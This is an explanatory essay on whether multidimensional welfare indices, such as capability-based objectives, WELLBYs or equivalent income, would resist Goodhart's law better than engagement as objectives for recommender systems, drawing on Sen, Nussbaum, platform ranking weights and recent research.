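# Multidimensional Welfare Indices as Objectives for Recommender Systems: Do They Resist Goodhart's Law?

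## Recommender objectives, Goodhart's law and welfare indices

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as posts, videos or products. Its builders give it an objective, meaning a quantity to make as large as possible. On most large platforms that quantity is some form of engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want and can differ from it. Some writers would replace it with a welfare index, which combines several measures of how well people's lives are going. It is an open question whether such an index would remain a good proxy under optimisation any better than engagement has. The choice of objective matters because ranking largely determines what people read and watch. To explain why platforms rank posts, Arvind Narayanan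 cites Instagram's report that by 2016, before it ranked its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it (*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A recommender that stops optimising for engagement still needs an objective, and Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask what it should be for social media in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

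### How a recommender ranks

Ranking starts with a cut. The system narrows everything it could show down to a few hundred candidates, because running the full prediction model on every post would take too long. For each remaining candidate, the model estimates how likely this particular user is to respond in each of several ways, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products and sorts the posts by the total. For user *u*, item *i* and *n* kinds of response:

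score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)

The probabilities *p* come from records of how similar users responded to similar posts, and the company chooses the weights *w*. X, formerly Twitter, published its weights in 2026. According to Social Media Today, which relied on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a copied link | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 2 |
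|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.220 |
| Fight | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.345 | 0.165 |

With X's weights, the fight ranks above the explanation. If the company cuts the reply weight from 5 to 2, the explanation ranks higher, even though the predictions stay the same. The order changes at a reply weight of 3.1.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. X gives a report a weight of −234, and some commentators inferred that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, corrects this by explaining that reports are so rare that even a meaningful predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score. In the example, a one-in-a-thousand predicted chance of a report would lower the explanation's score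 by 0.234, leaving it close to zero.

Companies also change the weights. In the version that Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By 2026, a reply counted as much as ten likes. There is no settled method for choosing these weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with seven large platforms. Platforms often want the weights that best keep users coming back over the long term, but experiments can test only a small share of the possible combinations, and data from ordinary use mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

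An "engagement" score already combines several signals. X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking function often has hundreds of further terms or adjustments, some of them scores for content quality. Engagement ranking therefore resembles a welfare index, which also adds up several signals at chosen weights, but its signals record what a user does on the platform from moment to moment. These signals are practical because every post shown yields feedback at once, whereas nobody can trace a user's satisfaction over a year back to the position of one post. Engagement ranking also holds attention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2020, those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the following three months.

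### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target. It began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England in 1970, when the Bank's economists found a stable statistical relationship between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship held for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main guide. In 1971 it moved away from direct limits on lending, and banks began to compete hard for deposits. They raised deposit rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and its relationship with them broke down within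 a couple of years of being estimated, while the one for M1 remained stable.

Goodhart noticed that abroad, too, the relationship that failed most badly was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen. He put the observation into a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. In the most quoted version, a statistical pattern that has held in the past "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it a catchier form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes the evidence as limited empirical observation with no deeper analysis.

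In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that the four often occur together.

Regressional effects come from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus a random error. The items with the highest proxy values then score well partly because they are valuable and partly because their errors happen to be positive, so their true values are on average lower than their proxy values. Some platforms predict how users would answer a survey question, such as whether a post was worth their time. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with the real answers. If the answer were the true goal and the relationship linear, a post three standard deviations above average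 on the prediction would be, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above average on the answer. Users still gain from such a ranking, but much less than the scores suggest. Ordinary noise therefore does not amount to proxy failure, in which further increases in the proxy lower the true value.

Extremal effects appear when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. More engagement may well go with more value across ordinary posts, but not among the few that spread furthest. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, compared the reach of posts with users' survey answers. For posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, "bad for the world" answers were more common than average and "good for the world" answers less common. An extremal effect could explain this pattern, but so could producers having learned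 what spreads. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Designers can correct for noise they have observed, but a sharp change outside the observed range is harder to anticipate.

In causal Goodhart effects, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises scores by altering the grades, without students learning anything. Notifications can have a similar effect on a platform. A user who opens an app unprompted probably values something in it, so visits are a reasonable proxy for value. But a company that sends more notifications increases visits directly, without giving users more of what they value. Narayanan reports that Facebook found that showing more notifications raised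 engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year.

Adversarial effects require another party with goals of its own. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular groups and pages for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. They mainly copied and reposted content that had high engagement rates. The British borrowers who redeposited their loans are another example. They had no objection to the Bank of England's target and may never have thought about it, but they made it useless as a guide by pursuing a profit.

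### Who games an objective

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post on an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The objection has some merit for recommenders, because the optimising software, content producers and the company's own teams can all game a score, meaning they can raise it without raising what it should measure. A safeguard against one of them may do nothing to stop the others.

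Goodhart's law can affect a recommender without an adversary or any intent in the software, because the system favours whatever scores well. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes clickbait as one of the earliest recognised cases. Systems that ranked items by the chance of a click rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. Designers added other measures, such as time spent on a page, but moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction. Watch time on YouTube looked like a reasonable proxy, since Google took longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, it had the side effect of favouring conspiracy theories, because viewers convinced that the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. This is one insider's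 account, which Thomas and Uminsky (2020) report in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*.

Producers, by contrast, often game metrics knowingly. Thomas and Uminsky point to dedicated marketplaces where people can buy fake clicks, reviews and followers. Much gaming involves no fakery. A former social media producer for Fox News, whom Narayanan quotes, described deliberately posting divisive content because it drew a lot of comments. Those comments were real, but they no longer indicated that a post was good.

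Company teams have targets too. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective:

- a topline goal for a team or the whole company, such as the number of daily users;
- a team goal over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a group of users who did not receive the new features;
- a test for launching a feature, usually over one or two weeks;
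- a term inside the ranking formula.

A team can meet a short-term goal with changes whose benefits appear during the test and whose harms appear later. Extra notifications, for example, could easily have passed a two-week test. Cunningham and colleagues record no case of a recommender team doing this on purpose, and the clearest example is from banking. Wells Fargo treated the number of products sold to each customer as a measure of long-term relationships, and staff under intense pressure to raise it opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent. Goodhart observes in his encyclopedia entry that authorities with a target to meet may also knowingly let others manipulate the outcome so that they can claim a success. A platform team whose numbers rise because of fake accounts is in much the same position.

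### Welfare measures and three proposals

Welfare economics judges whether one state of affairs is better than another for the people living in it. This requires a measure of how well each person is doing, and for much of the twentieth century the usual working measure was income. The reasoning was that people spend money on what they want, so someone with more money can satisfy more wants. Income is also easy to record and comes in a single unit. But it leaves out things that nobody buys, such as safety, unpaid care and clean air, and average income doesn't show who has the money. People with the same income can also have different standards of living, since a wheelchair user, for example, may need much more money than a neighbour to get to the same job.

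Reported happiness seemed to avoid these problems, since surveys can ask people directly how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, but people adapt to their circumstances. Someone who has lived for years with illness or subordination may lower their hopes and report contentment, and a policy guided by that answer would do nothing about the hardship. The economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach judges a life by what a person can really do and be, argued this forcefully. Governments now use sets of measures that, as Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe them, mix reports of how people feel, reports of what they did and statistics such as the unemployment rate. A composite index combines such a set into one number. Recommender designers face a similar choice of evidence. Engagement, like spending, records what people did with the options in front of them,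 and satisfaction surveys share the weaknesses of reported happiness.

There are three competing views on what should replace engagement. Followers of Sen's approach would give recommenders a multidimensional objective that covers the main things people need to be able to do and be. Others would keep a single score and focus on testing it thoroughly against the outcomes that matter. Still others, including Thomas and Uminsky, would track a range of measures without combining them into one number.

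## The case for a multidimensional capability objective

Sen's approach began as an argument about what people who favour equality should try to equalise. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) tested the main answers on the case of a disabled man who gets less satisfaction from extra income than other people do. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise the sum of everyone's satisfaction, would give him less money than the others because they get more satisfaction from it. The philosopher John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities, which every rational person presumably wants. On that measure the man is no worse off than anyone with the same goods, so he gets nothing extra. Equalising each person's total satisfaction would help him only if he is unhappy, so he would lose his claim to help if he had a cheerful disposition or expected a reward in the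 afterlife, even though he would still be disabled.

Sen argued that all these measures leave out whether a person can do certain basic things. His examples of "basic capabilities" were moving about, getting enough food, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the social life of the community. Goods are a means to these capabilities, and satisfaction is a mental reaction that may or may not follow. The argument counts against two obvious objectives for a recommender, the number of good posts it delivers and users' scores on a satisfaction survey, because the first measures goods and the second measures reactions. A capability objective would measure what people can do and be with the help of the feed.

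### From resources to capability sets

Disability is only one reason why a person's resources are a poor guide to how they live. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more but is more undernourished because of a parasitic disease and a faster metabolism. Sen thinks it obvious that the other person has the higher standard of living. Wealth can also be a poor guide to the health of a whole population. Between 1780 and 1820, the British death rate fell steadily although working-class wealth hardly rose. Over the next twenty years, wealth seems to have grown a little, but the death rate began to rise.

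Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that affect how well someone can turn a resource into a functioning. For example, a parasitic infection or a cold climate can increase the amount of food a person needs to be well nourished. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings they could achieve, given their resources and conversion factors.

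Sen writes this out formally in his short book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Let X be all the bundles of goods that a person can obtain. A function c lists the useful characteristics of a bundle x, such as the protein in food, and each function f in the set F is one way in which this person could use them. The capability set is then

Q = { f(c(x)) : x in X and f in F }

The set contains every combination of functionings the person can achieve with some obtainable bundle and some way of using it. Conversion factors determine F. For a feed, X would be the posts a user could see, c would record their topic, language and accuracy, and F would depend on the user's reading ability, eyesight and free time. A recommender changes X far more than F, because it can show someone a good article but can't give them a free half-hour to read it.

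The functionings a person ends up with are easier to observe than the whole set, but they don't show what else the person could have chosen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the difference between fasting and starving as one of Sen's reasons for the approach. A person on a religious fast and a person with no food may be equally undernourished, but the first could eat and has chosen not to. Engagement records can hide the same difference. Suppose two users never click on local news. One follows several local papers and scrolls past their posts, while the other's feed has never included any. An index of outcomes would count both as uninformed, and a system that maximised it would keep pushing local news at someone who doesn't want it. An index of opportunities would show room for improvement only for the second user.

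A person's opportunity depends on more than the number of options they have. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a tenth brand of washing powder adds much less than the chance to vote, and eradicating malaria improves people's lives even though it gives them no new option. A hundred more near-identical videos would likewise do little for a user's capability set. People must also be able to use the options they have. The same article describes a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. A setting that turns off personalised ranking gives users a similarly formal freedom if hardly any of them can find it.

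### Adaptive preferences

Sen distrusts reported satisfaction mainly because of adaptive preferences, the philosophical term for wishes that people have lowered to fit their circumstances. In *Commodities and Capabilities*, he describes such people's hardships as "suppressed and muffled in the scale of utilities" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The problem goes beyond surveys. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen separates three meanings of utility (pleasure, desire and choice), and platforms collect evidence of each. Satisfaction surveys measure something like pleasure. Users express desires when they follow a topic or ask to see more of it, and they make choices when they click or keep watching. Adaptation distorts desire as well as pleasure, because people without hope may not dare to want more. Choice has a different weakness. People also act out of loyalty or principle,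 so they don't always benefit from what they choose. For example, a user who spends an evening correcting a false rumour generates a lot of engagement but may dislike doing it.

Adaptation could cause a recommender to miss a user's loss of opportunity. A woman who used to post about politics might stop after receiving abuse. A few years later, she reports that the platform is fine, and her behaviour gives no sign that she wants to post. A system that learns from her answers and clicks would find nothing to correct, although she has lost a real opportunity to take part in public life.

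This reasoning is open to a charge of paternalism, because it lets a designer disagree with users who click on a feed and say they are happy with it. Sen replies that a person's own evaluation of their life can differ from their pleasures, desires and choices. Someone may scroll for two hours, enjoy it and still consider the evening wasted, and a designer who acts on that judgement isn't overriding it. Paternalism becomes an issue when the designer rejects what the person thinks on reflection. A designer may sometimes need to do this when preferences are adaptive, because years of hardship can shape reflection too. The capability set offers a partial test, since contentment is more suspect in someone who never had an alternative than in someone who turned one down. Sen also counts happiness as one valuable functioning among others, so a capability index could include satisfaction surveys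 as one of several measures.

### Which capabilities belong on the list

Before anyone can build such an index, someone has to decide what it should contain. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, drew up a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life
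- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum derives her list of capabilities from the requirements of human dignity and wants national constitutions to guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. She accepts that the list may need revision, but denies that a government can make up for a shortfall in one capability by providing more of another. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) builds the list into a simulation of homelessness policy. The list is incomplete as an objective for a recommender, though, because minimum levels can be used to identify people who fall short but not to rank posts for someone who is above every minimum.

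Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities. A person's activities and states are so numerous and so easy to subdivide that he considers choosing which to count a judgement about what is valuable. He wants the people concerned to make that judgement through public discussion and democratic procedures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that philosophers who settled it in advance would deny the role of democracy and of values that people may yet come to hold. He objects mainly to giving theorists the final word, and is willing to name basic capabilities, such as health and education, on which agreement is easy. A recommender company has to write some list because its engineers need to know what to measure, but it could follow Sen's advice by letting the people concerned decide what goes on it and keeping it open to change.

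The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns proposes a procedure for choosing capabilities rather than a single fixed list. In a 2003 article on gender inequality, she asks researchers to state their list explicitly, defend it in public and justify the method that produced it. They should describe capabilities at a level of detail that suits the purpose. For practical work, they should first draw up an ideal list, then a second one that allows for limited data and resources. The list should include everything important but no items that reduce to others. Robeyns's own list for gender inequality in Western societies has fourteen entries, including control over one's time, which is not a separate item in Nussbaum's list of ten.

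For a platform, the two-stage list is probably the most useful part of this, because companies tend to drop what they can't easily measure, and the ideal list would record what they dropped. What goes on the list also depends heavily on its purpose. *Open, to What End?* (Neophytou and Mitra, 2026) applies Sen's approach to open search engines, whose data and software are available for others to use. It starts from the reasons for wanting such engines, including national independence from American companies and better research, and works back to three functionings: critiquing a search system, copying it, and helping to build it. None of these would obviously belong on a list for news feed readers.

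Much of what such a list needs is already in Sen's and Nussbaum's work. Sen mentions the ability to "keep track of what is going on and what others are talking about". He points out that this takes more goods in a society where most people own radios and televisions than in a poorer one. The same now applies to platforms, since someone whose town council announces its decisions only on Facebook needs an account to follow local politics. A list for a news or video feed might look like this:

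| Capability | Closest existing entry | What a feed can contribute | What can stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following public events | Sen: keeping track of what is going on | Accurate reports in a language the user reads | Paywalls, weak reading skills |
| Taking part in public debate | Nussbaum: control over one's political environment | An audience for ordinary users' posts | Abuse, fear of an employer or the state |
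| Keeping up relationships | Nussbaum: affiliation | Posts from friends and family | Friends who use another platform |
| Learning and making things | Nussbaum: senses, imagination and thought | Lessons and demonstrations | No equipment, no quiet time |
| Enjoying oneself | Nussbaum: play | Entertainment | Videos without captions for deaf users |
| Controlling one's own time | Robeyns: control over time | Natural stopping points, fewer notifications | Habit, work that requires constant checking |

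This list includes entertainment, so a capability objective need not fill every feed with civic content. But not every ability deserves promotion. Capability theorists disagree about whether "capability" should cover only valuable doings and beings, and critics of that narrow definition point to abilities such as killing and polluting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On a feed, the ability to reach strangers includes the ability to harass them. A usable list would have to name the abilities a platform should limit as well as those it should expand.

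In 2022, Stray and colleagues collected a set of values relevant to recommenders, without basing it on Sen's work. They listed how to define such values and resolve trade-offs between them among the open problems. The capability approach gives reasons for including a value, but it doesn't solve that problem.

### Applying the approach to platforms

*It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* (Sgarro and Ramachandran, 2025) traces engagement ranking to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer and that getting what they prefer makes them better off. By that logic, time spent watching YouTube is time the user wanted to spend there, so more of it is better. An earlier working paper, *The Capability Approach and A Critique of the Design of Digital Spaces* (Sgarro and Ramachandran, 2023), argues that this assumption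 lets a platform treat its own interests and those of its users as identical. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) also disputes the usual justification for recommenders, that they benefit people by satisfying their preferences.

Sgarro and Ramachandran consider a man scrolling through X. He may not regard scrolling as part of a good life, he may be acting on false beliefs about medicine, and he may drift towards opinions like his own. Above all, the company works to shape the preferences it then satisfies. This is the strongest objection to engagement as an objective, because a system that can change what people want can raise its score without serving them any better. Following Sen, Sgarro and Ramachandran also reject satisfaction surveys, because users can get used to poor eyesight or a bad internet connection.

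Sgarro and Ramachandran propose looking at what the man could do as well as what he does. They call endless scrolling an "unfreedom" because personalisation keeps narrowing what he sees and because he can't easily leave for another platform when his contacts are all on this one. They also say that scrolling crowds out offline social life, but they treat this as common knowledge and offer no data. A new ranking formula might widen what the man sees, but it wouldn't let him take his contacts elsewhere. Sgarro and Ramachandran also want users to deliberate about which capabilities matter, and they think the approach best suits spaces for public conversation such as social media. Their article doesn't list the capabilities or give a ranking formula.

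In *From Engagement to Empowerment*, Vineis and Tolomei (2026) deal more directly with how recommenders work. They argue that work on fairness, diversity and transparency in recommenders has been fragmented, with each project concentrating on one stage of the system, and that the capability approach can unify it. Their main contribution is a formal mapping between the components of a recommender and the concepts of the approach, which they present as the first of its kind and as a reply to the common criticism that Sen's ideas are too abstract for engineers.

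The catalogue of items can be seen as resources, and the user's skills, time and device, together with the design of the interface, as conversion factors. Few people look beyond the ranked list, so it determines which opportunities are real in practice. What the user does next is a functioning. Engagement data record only functionings, and only those that take place on the platform.

Vineis and Tolomei report that their mapping reveals "structural and recursive gaps" that limit users' real opportunities. A job site could have both. If it showed engineering vacancies only to people with a certain degree, capable applicants without one would never see them, which would be a structural gap. These applicants could not click on vacancies they had not seen, so if the site treated the absence of clicks as a lack of interest, it would keep withholding those vacancies, and the gap would become recursive.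 Some applicants might adapt to the restriction too and stop considering engineering as a career.

The two researchers conclude that evaluation must go beyond engagement metrics and that users should take part in redesigning recommenders. In a note for their laboratory, *HERCOLE Lab Presented a Position Paper at ECIR 2026*, they describe the work as a position paper, so it should count as an argument about design, not as evidence that a capability-based recommender works better.

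Sgarro and Ramachandran don't discuss in their article whether a capability objective would resist gaming, and Vineis and Tolomei don't mention it in their abstract or their note. Both pairs use the capability approach mainly to judge and redesign platforms, and a standard used only for judging attracts less gaming than one that decides which posts get an audience. The United Nations has long compared countries using measures inspired by Sen, such as the Human Development Index, and researchers have written questionnaires that measure capabilities directly. Making such a measure the objective of a recommender would put it under much heavier and more constant pressure, so it could be a poor target even if it describes welfare well.

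### Three claims for resistance to Goodhart's law

The case that a capability index would survive that pressure could rest on three claims, about coverage, gaming and aggregation. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

According to the coverage argument, a longer list leaves fewer values unprotected. A system that maximises a score will sacrifice any amount of what the score omits for a slightly higher total. For example, a feed can consume a user's whole evening without lowering its score, unless the objective includes control over one's time, so that every lost hour counts against the feed. Sen's approach should help because it starts from the whole of a person's life, whereas engagement metrics start from what a platform happens to record.

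A multidimensional objective should be harder to game, because several measures are harder to fake together than one. A producer can buy clicks cheaply, but it is much harder to find one trick that raises clicks, readers' scores on a test of current events and their later ratings of how well they had spent their time. With enough different measures, making something good may become the easiest way to do well on all of them. This works only if the measures come from different sources, since a single network of fake accounts can produce likes, replies and shares.

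The claim about aggregation is that a suitable formula stops a gain in one dimension from hiding a loss in another. Suppose one feed scores 5 out of 10 for keeping users informed and 5 for leaving them in control of their time, while another scores 9 and 2. If the index is the sum of the scores, the second feed ranks higher, by 11 to 10. If the index is the lower of the two scores, the first feed ranks higher, by 5 to 2, and the company can raise the second feed's index only by giving users more control of their time.

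## The case for a single well-tested score

A recommender must show posts in a single order, however many measures its designers use. Even a feed that alternates between news stories and friends' posts makes a trade-off, at a rate of one story for one post. Supporters of a single score conclude that designers can't avoid trade-offs and should state them openly and test them.

Decancq and Schokkaert (2014), in *Beyond GDP*, argue that government officials who refuse to combine measures of income, health and safety still trade one for another whenever they make a decision. They add that these hidden trade-offs shift with public opinion and the strength of single-issue lobby groups, which can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a company rates its feed from 0 to 10 for informing users and for leaving them in control of their time. In spring, it launches a change that raises the information score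 by 1 point and lowers the control score by 3. In autumn, it launches another that lowers information by 2 points and raises control by 2. The feed is now a point worse on both. No fixed weights would have justified both changes, because the spring launch makes sense only if a point of information is worth more than three points of control, and the autumn launch only if it is worth less than one.

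Separate averages can also hide who is losing out. Decancq and Schokkaert imagine two societies of two people each. In the first, one person scores 100 for income and 10 for health, and the other scores 10 for income and 100 for health. In the second, one person scores 100 on both measures and the other scores 10 on both. Each measure has the same average and spread in both societies, so only a score for each person shows that someone in the second society is badly off on both measures. Similarly, a platform's separate averages for abuse and sleep would not show whether the users who received the most abuse also lost the most sleep.

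These arguments favour any single number, including a composite index of capabilities. The case against a composite index is that its weights hide value judgements and that it is hard to prove wrong. Suppose a company claims that its new ranking makes users more satisfied with their lives. It can test this by giving the ranking to a random half of its users, asking both halves the same question a year later and comparing the answers. With a ten-part index, it might find six gains and four losses, and whether that counted as a success would depend on the weights. Even if the ranking had no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent effect. Fixing the weights in advance would make the total as testable as any other number, but a rise in the total would not show that the weights were right.

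Economists have tested rankings against a single outcome. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to buyers and what they pay. Personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus than a bestseller list did, though some customers gained much more than others. Consumer surplus suits a shop better than a news feed, and supporters of a single score propose other measures for feeds.

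### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Britain's statistics office measures life satisfaction by asking people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a one-point rise on this 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. In the guidance's example, a policy tested in a randomised trial raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. Each participant gains 0.4 WELLBYs over the two years, worth £2,600 a year.

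A single score is attractive because respondents do the weighing themselves. Nobody has to decide beforehand how much friendship counts against health, and analysts can compare very different programmes. The Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY*, which makes the case for the measure, reports that psychotherapy in low-income countries produced about five times as much wellbeing per dollar as cash transfers. Respondents also don't need to know what affects them. *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, explains that analysts look for statistical relationships between people's circumstances and their answers, rather than asking people how much something changed their satisfaction. A user's answers could therefore provide evidence that a feed was harming them, even if they didn't suspect it.

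The calculation makes two strong assumptions: that a move from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a move from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody. Life satisfaction also responds weakly to small events. HM Treasury has little confidence in estimates for something like an extra trip to the cinema, and a single post affects life satisfaction far less.

A large platform could still use the question to test a whole ranking system. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial needs about 157,000 respondents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 points. Across a million users, even an effect that small would add up to 20,000 WELLBYs a year, or £260 million at the Treasury's price.

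However, designers can't use the survey to decide which of two posts to put first. They need a faster signal that predicts the survey's results. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for users' wellbeing, suggests following up with willing users days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate systems, and would train on the answers only after validating them. In video recommendation, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as scarce but more accurate than behaviour. Those answers are about a video, though, so someone would still have to show that satisfaction with videos predicts satisfaction with life.

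### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed a score that covers several dimensions but lets each person set the trade-off rates. Equivalent income answers a hypothetical question: if everything in your life apart from money were at a fixed reference level, such as good health, what income would make that life exactly as good, in your own view, as the one you have now? Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, calculates it by adding amounts that people are willing to pay to their ordinary income, or subtracting them. For someone in poor health,

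equivalent income = actual income − the most they would pay for good health

Suppose Anna has no back pain and would need an extra £10,000 a year to accept it. Ben and Carl both have back pain. Ben would give up £4,000 a year to be rid of it, and Carl would give up £12,000.

| | Income | Back pain | Equivalent income, reference "no pain" | Equivalent income, reference "pain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
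| Anna | £24,000 | No | £24,000 | £34,000 |
| Ben | £30,000 | Yes | £26,000 | £30,000 |
| Carl | £30,000 | Yes | £18,000 | £30,000 |

An index with the same weights for everyone would treat Ben and Carl as equally well off. With "no pain" as the reference, equivalent income puts Carl £8,000 lower because pain matters more to him. The table also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the ranking can depend on the reference. Anna is worse off than Ben if the reference is a life without pain, but better off if it is a life with pain. *Inequality, income, and well-being* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) reports that an earlier version of the idea lost popularity partly because the reference values seemed arbitrary. *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living* (Fleurbaey and Ponthiere, 2019) finds that when people disagree about what makes a life worth living, the measure can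 rank someone whose life is not worth living above someone whose life is. The paper fixes this by subtracting an income threshold.

Decancq and colleagues use "preferences" to mean people's well-informed and well-considered ideas of a good life. People's choices don't always reveal these preferences, so a platform couldn't read them from clicks. In *Measuring multidimensional well-being when preferences differ*, Burone and Decancq (2023) ask people to choose between their actual life situation and a series of hypothetical ones, and allow for incomplete preferences. A platform could similarly ask whether a user would prefer their present feed or one with less abuse and fewer posts from friends. Rankings based on estimated preferences seem fairly stable. *Does going beyond income make a difference* summarises a study of Flemish adults in which Defloor, Verhofstadt and Van Ootegem estimated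 preferences from different kinds of wellbeing data. The overall ranking of individuals changed little with the data used, but the profile of the worst off did change.

In *Well-being measurement and fairness*, Fleurbaey argues that neither subjective wellbeing measures, such as life satisfaction, nor measures of opportunity meet his conditions for respecting people's preferences. For example, two people might agree entirely about what makes a life good and still report different levels of life satisfaction because one of them rates more generously.

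Equivalent income is a composite index with personal weights, and a capability theorist could apply it to a list of functionings. The remaining disagreement with the multidimensional view is therefore about who sets the weights and how anyone could check them. But personal weights can conflict with the principle that a person who has more of everything than another is better off.

### Value anchored to one trusted signal

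Both of these scores need surveys, which most users never answer. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) instead infers value from behaviour that a platform already records. It treats value as a latent variable, which is real but can't be observed directly. A user either values an item or doesn't, and the objective is the probability that they do, given everything they did with it. This objective replaces an engagement formula with hand-picked weights.

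The method requires designers to choose an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning they are willing to assume. For Twitter notifications, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They did not assume that a "favourite" always shows value, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

Users press "See less often" on only a fraction of the notifications they don't value, so the researchers first had to estimate that fraction. They could then work out what other behaviour indicates. Among notifications that users have clicked on,

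chance that a reply goes with no value = "See less often" rate after a reply ÷ "See less often" rate for unvalued notifications

Suppose users press the button on 2% of the clicked notifications they don't value, but on only 0.1% of the clicked notifications they reply to. Dividing 0.1% by 2% shows that 5% of the replies went to unvalued notifications, so a reply after a click would indicate value with a probability of 95%. This calculation works only if, once a user has clicked, replying doesn't itself change how likely they are to press the button.

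The researchers fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. Its results depended heavily on their assumptions about which actions influence which:

| Behaviour | Probability of value, first version | Probability of value, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Clicking a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |

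In the first version, most kinds of engagement lowered the estimated probability of value from its starting point of 0.5. The researchers traced this to a missing connection between opening a notification and pressing "See less often", since people often open a notification to find out what it is before they press the button. Once the model allowed for that, the results looked sensible. The correction was reasonable, but it means the researchers' own expectations helped select the final model.

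Milli and colleagues also made an assumption that is harder to accept. To estimate how people treat notifications they don't value, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with others that an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this step a heuristic and warn that if the algorithm had been built to attract clicks, users might click more for reasons unrelated to value. The score could then partly measure engagement, which it was meant to replace.

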